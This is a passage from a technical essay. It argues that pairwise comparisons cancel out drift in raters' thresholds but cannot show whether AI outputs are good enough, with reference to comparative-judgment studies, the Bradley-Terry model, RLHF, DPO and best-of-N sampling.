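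This suggests that comparisons can detect improvements that labels miss. In the earlier example, the share of flawed outputs fell from 50% to 10%, but the flag rate rose from 50% to 53% because the rater's threshold fell. Suppose that a rater with the same sensitivity of 1 instead compares the old and new models' answers to the same prompts, and that the two models' flaws are unrelated. In 45% of pairs, only the old answer is flawed, and the rater prefers the new answer in 76% of these. In 5%, only the new answer is flawed, and the rater mistakenly prefers it in 24% of these. In the other half, both answers are flawed or both are sound, so the wins split evenly. Overall, the new model wins about 60% of the comparisons, wherever the rater's threshold is. The developer has to pair old answers with new ones, because comparing two answers from the same model would not reveal the improvement.

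The argument depends on prevalence affecting the threshold and not sensitivity, which is the pattern that the meta-analysis of visual search found.

### Comparing exam scripts

Examiners in schools and universities differ in how strict they are, a problem similar to the one AI developers face. Some researchers have proposed that examiners compare students' scripts in pairs instead of marking them, a method known as comparative judgment. A statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry then turns the choices into a scale. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) note in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that each examiner's strictness cancels out, so it only matters whether examiners agree on the order.

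Advocates often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who denied that absolute judgment exists and wrote that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". On this view, an examiner who marks a single essay is comparing it with other essays they remember, and an explicit comparison only gives everyone the same reference point. Range-frequency theory gives a similar explanation for drifting labels.

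But as Kelly and colleagues point out, advocates usually leave out the second half of Laming's claim, that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing than at giving absolute judgments, but he didn't think they were good at either. He concluded that exams should stick to questions with objectively correct answers.

The method's best-known advocate in England is Alastair Pollitt, who developed an adaptive version. After each round of choices, an algorithm estimates the quality of every script and then pairs scripts that seem similar in quality. These pairings help more to determine the order than pairing an excellent script with a terrible one, which it will nearly always beat. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays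 and reported a reliability of 0.97, where the maximum is 1. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between scripts.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed that such figures can be misleading. In their simulations, adaptive pairing produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data. To see how this could happen, suppose the judges toss a coin for every pair. An essay that wins its first few contests gets a high estimate, so the algorithm starts pairing it with other lucky essays. It wins about half of these contests, as the algorithm predicts for a strong essay facing strong opponents, so its estimate stays high. It is seldom paired with low-ranked essays, so there is little chance to discover that its early wins were luck. Supporters of the method have accepted part of this criticism.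 *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* describes the method as a successful innovation but acknowledges a problem in its adaptive component.

The dispute is about how the algorithm selects pairs and how researchers calculate reliability, so it does not affect the cancellation argument. But it makes a reliability of 0.97 from an adaptive exercise weak evidence that comparisons beat conventional marking. Kelly and colleagues also mention a simpler reason for high reliability. Examiners usually mark a script once or twice, whereas judges in a comparative exercise see each script many times.

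These repetitions take time. In one study of short science reports that Kelly and colleagues discuss, a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) report in *Beyond reliability* that the five teachers in the science-report study still spent 14 hours comparing 154 responses, whereas marking them took three hours.

### Comparisons against rating scales

A fairer test gives the same people the same items in both formats. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement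 to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

Zhao and colleagues found that comparisons kept their advantage over ratings when the number of judgments was equalized. The check mattered because each expert had made 612 comparisons per quality but only 50 ratings. A long series of comparisons can also break the ties that a five-point scale leaves among many paintings, an advantage unrelated to drift.

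Drift may still play a part in ratings. Motoyoshi (2020), in *Adaptive comparison matrix*, observes that people who rate a series of images have to fit their impressions to the scale before they know how good or bad the images will get, so their use of the scale can fluctuate from trial to trial. The usual objection to comparisons is their number, since 100 images form 4,950 pairs. Motoyoshi reduces this number by showing several images at once and asking for the one that stands out most. Choosing one image out of four settles three comparisons, and choosing both the best and the worst would settle five of the six. In Motoyoshi's simulations, showing four or more images at a time took about a third as many responses as showing pairs.

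### Why AI training adopted comparisons

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The format suited the task because someone watching a simulated robot attempt a backflip can easily say which of two attempts was better, but would struggle to score either one out of ten and apply the same standard a hundred clips later. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the approach to language models and collected rankings, which are efficient because a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons.

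Comparisons also make it easier to combine judgments from many people, because each contractor's strictness cancels out, as it does for examiners. Ratings from strict and lenient contractors would need adjusting before a reward model could learn from both.

The missing zero point does little harm during training. If a reward model added 10 to every score, rejection sampling would keep the same answers, because their order would not change. Reinforcement learning would favor the same behavior, because every alternative would gain the same 10 points. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also uses only relative judgments. If a developer only wants the next model's answers to be better than the current one's, collecting absolute scores can seem unnecessary, because the training algorithm will not use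 the extra information.

### Do people agree more when they compare AI outputs?

Recent studies of AI outputs also support comparisons, but the margin is less consistent than in the work on paintings. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. The translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations shown side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. The same three translators judged each text in every format. The researchers measured how well the translators agreed about which translation was better using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

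| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Plain comparisons were barely more consistent than judging one translation at a time. The best results came when translators saw both texts and still judged each one in detail. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing another output, which can also help with absolute judgments. The study was a hard test for comparisons, though, because Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality.

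The difference was much larger in a study of legal work. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate drafts that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed the model to write at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers either compared the drafts in pairs or scored them with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that earn or lose points. When comparing pairs, they preferred the draft written at the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked that draft higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

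Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task and found an average correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling makes the gap look wider than it is for a single judgment. Three levels can be ranked in only six ways, so combining enough slightly better judgments gives the correct order on most tasks.

In the study, lawyers found comparisons quicker and better at recovering the intended order, but this provides little evidence about drift, because each lawyer who used the rubric scored all three drafts for a task one after another. A slow change in strictness would have affected all three scores about equally and left their order intact. The rubrics themselves may account for much of the gap. On individual criteria, drafts from different levels received the same number of points about three quarters of the time.

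Comparisons can also be noisy. In Yang and colleagues' study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

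Ordinary noise could fully explain a repeat rate of 68%, without any change in people's preferences. Under Thurstone's law, someone with stable preferences will still sometimes choose differently. If the person has an 80% chance of choosing A each time, the two choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation ignores ties and treats all pairs alike. A developer can average out such noise by collecting more comparisons, but collecting more labels from raters whose thresholds have all moved the same way will not restore the old standard.

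These studies are evidence that comparisons are often more consistent than scores at a given time. None of them changed the share of poor items while people were judging, so the claim that comparisons also resist drift still rests mainly on the cancellation argument.

### A stable order can follow the wrong standard

A rater can be perfectly consistent by always picking the longer answer. In Yang and colleagues' study, the better drafts were usually also longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality drafts to reverse which draft in each pair was longer, and lawyers made 300 further comparisons. Under the researchers' assumptions, about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better drafts was associated with length. Some of this may be legitimate, because a thorough legal analysis takes more space. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to reward length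 itself, and comparisons would not prevent this even though they cancel out the rater's threshold.

Pollitt has argued that there could hardly be better evidence of quality than many judges independently preferring the same piece of work. Kelly and colleagues answer with a study in which students and teachers compared reports on a chemistry experiment. Both groups produced highly reliable scales (0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers), but the students cared more about recalling facts and the teachers more about scientific explanation.

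Suppose, with invented numbers, that report A scores 9 for recall and 5 for explanation, and report B scores 6 and 9. A judge who gives recall 70% of the weight scores A at 7.8 and B at 6.9, and so prefers A. A judge who gives explanation 70% of the weight scores them at 6.2 and 8.1, and so prefers B. Each judge could give the same answer every time. Becoming stricter would lower both reports' scores equally and leave a judge's preference unchanged, but changing the weights could reverse it.

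Egelandsdal and Færstad tried the adaptive method on 107 law exam papers at a Norwegian university. The rankings were reliable, at 0.85 to 0.89, though adaptive pairing may have inflated these figures. More than 90% of the resulting grades were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half matched exactly. The mismatches alone do not show which grades were wrong, since a single examiner had marked most papers the first time. However, an expert review of papers with conflicting grades suggested a further problem, that the comparisons had often favored clear structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning.

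The ranking also contained no grades, so course coordinators had to look for bends in the curve of scores where one grade might end and the next begin. Sometimes more than one bend was defensible. The coordinators then read the papers on either side of each possible boundary and decided whether those papers met the standard for the grade, which again required a threshold.

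## The case that comparisons cannot replace labels: no record of whether either output is good enough

More comparisons would not have shown the coordinators of the Norwegian law exam where each grade began. Two lines of algebra prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, no number of comparisons can show where "good enough" begins.

### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. Pick any number c(x) for each prompt and add it to the scores of all the answers to that prompt:

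r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and the added number drops out of it:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The chance that A beats B is therefore the same under both sets of scores, and so is the reward model's training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary separately for each prompt.

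Suppose an answer is acceptable if its true score is at least zero. Two answers to one prompt score 2 and 0.5, so both are acceptable. Two answers to another prompt score −3 and −4.5, so neither is. In both pairs, the scores differ by 1.5 and raters prefer the better answer in 82% of comparisons. A million comparisons would give an almost perfect estimate of that difference but no information about whether either score is above zero.

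A reward model still has to return a number, so developers set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to add up to zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes earlier projects that shifted rewards so that they averaged zero for every prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. With this penalty, both pairs in the example score 0.75 and −0.75. A developer who used zero as the pass mark would accept one answer from each pair, which would be wrong for both prompts.

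The penalty in *Helping or Herding?* makes reward models comparable with one another, but it does not tie their scores to any level of quality. Developers sometimes combine several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores as a cautious estimate. If each model has its own constants, the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest constant.

### Groups that raters never compare

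The same argument applies to any group of outputs that no comparison links to the rest. We can draw each output as a dot, with a line between any two that a rater has compared. The resulting network has one free constant if the lines connect all the dots, and one for each separate piece if they don't.

Preference data for language models usually splits into many groups with no comparisons between them, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A dataset with 50,000 prompts then leaves 50,000 constants undetermined, one for each prompt. Outputs from different years also form separate groups if raters only compare answers from the current model.

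Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank the language models. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site's policy of retiring older models can break up the network of comparisons, leaving groups of models with no matches between them. In the paper's simulations, rankings closely followed the models' true skill when the network was dense, but four models were ranked in the wrong places when it was sparse.

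In theory, a few comparisons are enough to link two groups, but they give a poor estimate of the distance between them. For two closely matched outputs, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons between them. With four comparisons, the standard error is 1 point, which is the difference between winning 50% and 73% of the time. With 100 comparisons, it is 0.2.

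Even when comparisons connect all the outputs, they determine scores only up to an added constant. A developer who has raters compare June's answers with January's can learn that June's are 0.8 points better, but not whether either set is acceptable. Comparing answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends, would link the prompts but still not show whether any of the answers are acceptable.

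### When raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

The proof assumes that a single score per answer explains the raters' choices, which may not hold for real choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what training finds when it doesn't. They prove that the probabilities of one answer beating another for a given prompt fit the Bradley-Terry model if and only if they match those produced by drawing the winner from one distribution of answers and the loser, independently, from another. A developer who creates winning answers by editing losing ones may violate this condition, because each winner then depends on its loser.

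When the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Pairs that raters compared more often get more weight, so the scores depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

Fitted scores can depend heavily on which pairs raters see. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If raters see all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If they see only the first two pairs, the best fit puts A 0.85 points above B and 1.69 above C, and predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

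Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory with simulated preferences, some of which fit the model and some of which did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the same target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model fit and 6.6 where it did not. More data made the scores converge, but they still described the preferences poorly where the model did not fit. In both cases the zero point is undetermined, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores.

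They also measure how well connected a network is, rather than just whether it is connected. Connectivity is low when two scoring rules could nearly agree on the score gaps between the answers that raters compared but still disagree about the answers the developer will need to score. To try the measure on real data, they trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on UltraFeedback, the most general of the four.

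| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity concentrate on safety, and models trained on them did worse than the model trained on SHP, despite their larger score gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of their other differences. The result still suggests a problem for a developer whose model is changing, because old comparisons may provide little information about the differences between new answers. Even high connectivity would not supply an anchor. Connectivity depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so the constant c(x) has no effect on it.

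### The least bad of N

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It works like rejection sampling, except that the chosen answer goes to a user instead of into training data. The method needs only the order of the answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that orders all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N sampling.

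The best of N answers may still be unacceptable. Suppose that only 5% of a model's answers to a hard prompt are acceptable, and that the reward model ranks them perfectly. All the candidates will be unacceptable 81% of the time with N = 4, and 19% of the time with N = 32. If only 0.5% of answers are acceptable, all 32 candidates will be unacceptable 85% of the time. The user receives an answer every time, and its score doesn't show whether it is acceptable, because a top score from a plain Bradley-Terry model only means that the other candidates were worse.

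Real reward models also make mistakes, and a larger N creates more chances for error. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) argues that this matters most for hard prompts. When nearly every candidate is bad, an additional one is unlikely to be good, but the reward model may overrate it.

One experiment used a small language model to continue movie reviews. In place of human raters, a sentiment classifier judged a continuation acceptable if its sentiment was positive. A score of zero did mark the reward model's threshold for acceptability, because the simulated raters could reject both continuations in a pair. For each of 1,000 test prompts, the highest-scoring candidate won. The number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the winners' average quality improved. Both can happen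 because the highest of 32 noisy scores is much more likely to be above zero than a single score is.

These counts illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how often it occurs in deployed systems, because sentiment is far simpler than the qualities people look for in a chatbot's answer. The counts also come from a reward model with a zero point. A system without a zero point cannot reject even the winners that it would have correctly scored as unacceptable if it had one.

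### Learning from the better of two bad answers

A similar problem arises in training. Rafailov and colleagues show that each DPO update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The update is weighted by σ(r_rejected − r_chosen), which is close to 1 when the current scores strongly favor the rejected answer and close to 0 when they strongly favor the chosen one. The weight is 0.18 for both the sound pair, with scores of 2 and 0.5, and the unacceptable pair, with scores of −3 and −4.5, because the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher in each.

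In the Apollo 11 example, the entry "A over B" therefore trains the model toward an answer that wrongly puts Alan Shepard on the mission. A model that gives A instead of B has improved, but nothing in the comparison shows that the model should improve further. If no rater ever sees a fully correct answer to that prompt, A ranks as the best answer available in the training data.

Rejection sampling can compound the error. If all the candidates for a prompt are wrong, the model learns to imitate a wrong answer. A developer could drop such prompts, but would first have to identify them.

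### Two histories with the same record

The missing zero point also limits what a developer can learn from old comparisons. Suppose that two companies each have raters compare pairs of answers from their current model every quarter. Over a year, the first company's model improves and the second company's gets worse. The table gives the true scores of a typical pair of answers, with acceptability again starting at zero.

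| Quarter | Improving model | Declining model | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 and −4.5 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 82% |
| 2 | −1.5 and −3.0 | 0.5 and −1.0 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.5 and −1.0 | −1.5 and −3.0 | 82% |
| 4 | 2.0 and 0.5 | −3.0 and −4.5 | 82% |

The first model starts the year with two unacceptable answers and ends it with two sound ones, while the second does the reverse. Yet both companies record the same pattern of choices in every quarter. The texts of the answers would differ, so someone could reread them to find out whether a model had improved or declined. But that person would be judging whether the answers were acceptable, which is the judgment the comparisons were supposed to replace.

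If a third company's model did not change while its raters became much stricter, its comparisons would also look the same from quarter to quarter. This stability makes comparisons attractive. It arises because a rater's threshold cancels when they compare two impressions, but the level of quality cancels too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer cannot keep the protection against threshold drift and also recover the level from the same comparisons.

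The table assumes that the gap between the two answers stays at 1.5, but a real model's answers may become closer in quality as it improves. Raters would then split more evenly, and the developer would notice. But raters also split evenly between two equally bad answers, so the developer couldn't tell from a win rate drifting toward 50% whether the model was getting better or worse.

Comparing old answers with new ones shows whether a model is getting better or worse, provided raters apply the same preferences to both, but it doesn't show whether the model is good enough. Suppose a developer releases ten upgrades, and the typical answer from each version beats the one before it 60% of the time. Each upgrade then adds about 0.41 points to the typical answer's score, and the tenth upgrade's typical answer beats the original's 98% of the time. If the original's typical answer scored −6, the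 latest version's scores about −1.95, which is still unacceptable.

### Why policy training does not need the constant

Defenders of comparisons have a good reply, which is the earlier point that adding 10 to every score leaves training unchanged. The mathematics shows why. In the usual form of RLHF, the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards while keeping it close to a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution that maximizes it:

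π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of doing so. Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore shifts the reference model's probabilities toward answers with high scores.

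Adding c(x) to every score multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

The two pairs from the start of the section lead to the same result in training. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, and β is 1. The odds of A to B start at 0.67. With scores of 2 and 0.5, training multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.48, which brings them to 2.99 and raises A's share to 75%. Scores of −3 and −4.5 also differ by 1.5, so the multiplier is the same and A's share again rises to 75%.

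DPO relies on the same cancellation. Solving the formula for the reward gives an expression containing Z(x), which would take an enormous amount of computation because it covers every possible answer. A comparison needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the language model directly on comparisons. They treat reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt as equivalent, because any one of them is enough to find the best model.

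The constant need not slow training, either. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be very slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The speed depends on the variance of the scores for each prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers, so a constant cancels out here too. Their proof assumes exact calculations, whereas real training uses a sample of answers, and a large constant can then add noise. Developers can deal with this by centering the scores.

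### Where this reply stops

The probabilities in the formula add up to 1 for every prompt, even when every answer is bad. The trained model will therefore produce an answer unless declining is one of the options. Deciding whether anyone should see that answer is a separate step that depends on the level of its score.

A company might want its customer service chatbot to send an answer when the score is above zero and pass the conversation to a human otherwise. Rho and Lee give this kind of escalation as an example of what plain comparison data cannot support. If the best answer has a true score of −3, the conversation should go to a human. But if the reward model adds 5 to every score for that prompt, the answer scores 2 and the chatbot sends it, even though the preferences between answers are unchanged. Retraining the reward model may also change the constant added to each prompt's scores,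 so a cutoff that worked before could let through much worse answers afterward.

The same problem arises when a company decides whether to release a new model. A 60% win rate against the previous version is a good reason to prefer the new one if the company must offer one of them. But it does not show whether serious errors occur in one answer in ten or one in a thousand, which the company may need to know before offering either.

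Comparing quality across prompts also depends on the constants. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of four answers. Two are answers to one prompt, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and two are answers to another, with scores of 1.0 and −0.5. The developer keeps one answer from each prompt. If the reward model adds 3 to the second prompt's scores, they become 4.0 and 2.5, and the developer keeps both answers to that prompt instead. Developers face this choice when they filter training data, and a similar one when they look for the kinds of request that their model handles worst.

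In practice, scores across prompts are more useful than the proof might suggest. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool of 378 prompts with four answers each. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order within each prompt but removed much of the information about the prompt's overall level, and the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

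Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their constants must have carried some information about quality. This is compatible with the proof, which shows only that comparisons do not determine the constants. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so if it learns to give vague answers low scores on one prompt, it will probably do the same on others.

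But a developer cannot count on comparison training to get these levels right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset that includes absolute ratings. Models that learned each prompt's average rating selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than models with standard Bradley-Terry training did. In a separate experiment, models that learned only the rating differences within each prompt ordered answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately than models that also learned the averages (76.1% against 75.3%). Yet the answers they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. A benchmark that tests only the order within prompts would have given a higher score to the models that were worse at selecting answers across prompts.

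All of these results concern relative quality, since a filter that keeps the top 30% will keep 30% of any pool, however bad. Separating safe outputs from unsafe ones also requires a fixed standard. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into someone else's email account. One answer gives complete instructions, and another leaves out a step. Raters asked to pick the safer answer will choose the second nearly every time, and the reward model will learn to score it well above the first. Comparing the two answers cannot show that both should be blocked.

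A developer can place the boundary by having people label a sample of outputs as safe or unsafe. The boundary's position then depends on the threshold those people used.

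## Whether changing prevalence also distorts comparisons

A shift in a rater's threshold alone cannot change which of two answers the rater prefers, because the threshold cancels out of the comparison. But the share of flawed outputs might affect comparisons in other ways, for instance by changing which pairs raters see or which qualities they pay attention to. The best evidence would come from experiments that vary prevalence while people compare two items. Prevalence studies in psychology often describe their task as a "forced choice" between two alternatives, but this does not mean that people compared two items.

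### Two meanings of "forced choice"

The two alternatives in a forced-choice task can be two items, such as two images of which only one contains a signal, or two possible answers to a question about a single item. *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks* (McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues, 2001) describes both uses. The dot experiments by Lyu and colleagues were of the second kind, with "blue" and "not blue" as the alternatives. That choice is equivalent to a yes-or-no label, so the results are not evidence for or against drift in pairwise comparisons.

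In the standard two-item task, every pair contains exactly one target, so prevalence is fixed at 50%. But when AI raters compare two answers, both may be flawed or both may be sound, so prevalence can differ from 50%.

When a pair contains exactly one flawed answer, even a rater who takes prevalence into account should make the same choice at any prevalence. Suppose a rater thinks answer A has an 80% chance of being flawed and answer B a 40% chance. The odds of a flaw are then 4 to 1 for A and 0.67 to 1 for B. If the rater learns that exactly one of the two is flawed, McKenzie and colleagues show that the correct odds that A is the flawed one are 4 divided by 0.67, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the rater should divide both original odds by nine, which lowers the separate chances to 31% and 7% but leaves the ratio of the odds at 6 to 1.

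People don't follow this rule exactly. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in single general-knowledge statements, then asked again after pairing each true statement with a false one. The correct rule did not describe how their confidence changed. Under one rule that remained plausible, people can give the alternative too little weight. If the rater divided A's odds by only the square root of B's, their confidence that A is the flawed answer would drop from 83% to 62% as prevalence fell, although they would still choose B. A developer who also asks how much better B is could therefore see preferences weaken while the choices stayed the same.

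Prevalence can still affect judgments when people see two items side by side. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person. Mismatches made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the pairs. People were more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches were rare, which the study attributes to a shift in their threshold. *When experience does not promote expertise* also found that thresholds shifted when matches and mismatches were unbalanced and people received feedback. The wider literature is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance and another that found people were significantly worse at detecting rare mismatches.

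A tie button can bring threshold drift into comparison data, because a rater who can call two answers "about equal" needs a threshold for how different the answers have to seem. Deciding whether two faces belong to the same person takes a similar threshold. Suppose a rater's sensitivity is 1 and they declare a tie whenever their two impressions differ by less than half a standard deviation. They will call a flawed answer and a sound one equal in 22% of comparisons. If they start to require a difference of a full standard deviation, the figure rises to 42% for the same pairs.

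A single PubMed search found no experiment that varied the share of bad items while people chose the better of two, but it could easily have missed one, especially in computer science. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could mix the same 50 pairs into one stream with many flawed answers and another with few, then check whether people's choices in those pairs differed.

### What changes even if raters do not

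A change in the prevalence of flawed answers changes the mix of pairs. If a developer pairs answers at random and a share p of them are flawed, the chance that a pair contains one flawed and one sound answer is 2p(1 − p).

| Flawed answers | One flawed, one sound | Both sound | Both flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

Only a pair with one flawed and one sound answer can directly teach a reward model that the flaw makes an answer worse. When half of all answers are flawed, 1,000 comparisons contain about 500 such pairs. When 10% are flawed, they contain about 180, and the developer would need nearly 2,800 comparisons to get 500 such pairs. These pairs also become rarer when a model gets much worse, because most pairs then contain two flawed answers.

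The assumption of random pairing may be too optimistic, because both answers in a pair usually respond to the same prompt and hard prompts tend to produce more flaws. Suppose the model never gives a flawed answer on 80% of prompts and gives one half the time on the rest. The overall prevalence of flawed answers is still 10%, but only 10% of pairs contain one flawed and one sound answer.

When both answers are sound or both are flawed, raters must choose on some basis other than the flaw. Suppose they choose the longer answer 60% of the time in these pairs, and that length makes no difference when only one answer is flawed. With random pairing, the longer answer wins 55% of all comparisons when 50% of answers are flawed and 58% when 10% are. A reward model trained on the second set of comparisons will learn a stronger preference for length, even though the raters have not changed.

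Answers may also become closer in quality as a model improves. If the gap between two answers falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, the better one wins 57% of comparisons instead of 82%, and two raters agree with each other 51% of the time instead of 70%. A developer who monitors agreement might conclude that the raters have become careless. The developer also needs about 180 comparisons instead of about 12 to tell which answer is better, if that requires an estimated gap two standard errors from zero.

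The usual Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for how clear each choice was. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChARM* that treating all pairs alike can make a reward model overfit noisy data. They train a reward model for role-playing chatbots to separate the two responses' scores by a wider margin when a second signal from the same model suggests more confidence in the preference. They report a 13% improvement over the standard method at ranking preferences, but the gain may be smaller for other tasks because role-play quality is unusually subjective.

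Comparisons become less informative about flaws when the mix of pairs changes and gaps in quality shrink. Neither change affects which answer a rater would choose in a given pair, so the 50 repeated pairs in the proposed experiment would show no effect.

### When two answers are bad in different ways

A rater's choice between the same two answers could change if the answers have different kinds of flaw. The best evidence comes from an experiment with dots and circles. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, first asked 883 students to judge the darkness of patterns that contained between 12 and 90 dots. Everyone saw the same six patterns, along with five others that were mostly sparse for some students and mostly dense for the rest. The students' judgments of the six shared patterns depended on the other five, as range-frequency theory predicts.

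In a second experiment, students saw two patterns and judged the difference or the ratio between their darkness. Mellers and Birnbaum used these answers to infer how dark each pattern seemed, and this time the other patterns shown appeared to make no difference. In a third experiment, students compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle, and the inferred darkness did depend on the other patterns.

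This supports the case for comparisons when both answers have the same kind of flaw, but casts doubt on it when a rater has to weigh one kind against another. In the earlier range-frequency example, the judged severity of one output rose from 0.50 to 0.69 as the model improved. Suppose that output contains a factual error, and the rater compares it with an accurate but rude answer whose rudeness has a severity of 0.60. If only factual errors have become rarer, the severity of the rudeness stays at 0.60. The rater first prefers the answer with the error, at 0.50, but later prefers the rude one because the error has risen to 0.69. If both answers had contained factual errors, their order would not have changed.

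Mellers and Birnbaum varied the spacing of the stimuli rather than the share of bad items, and asked for the size of a difference rather than a choice. They also compared groups who saw different patterns, so their results do not show how quickly one person's judgments would change. Still, the second and third experiments differ as one would expect if a shift in context cancels out only when it affects both sides of the comparison.

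A decline in errors could also do the opposite and make accuracy matter less. People doing visual searches stop looking sooner when targets are rare, and a rater who hasn't seen a factual error all week may stop checking facts and judge mainly by tone. Changing the weights can reverse a preference, as in the earlier example of two chemistry reports. The scores here, out of 10, are also invented.

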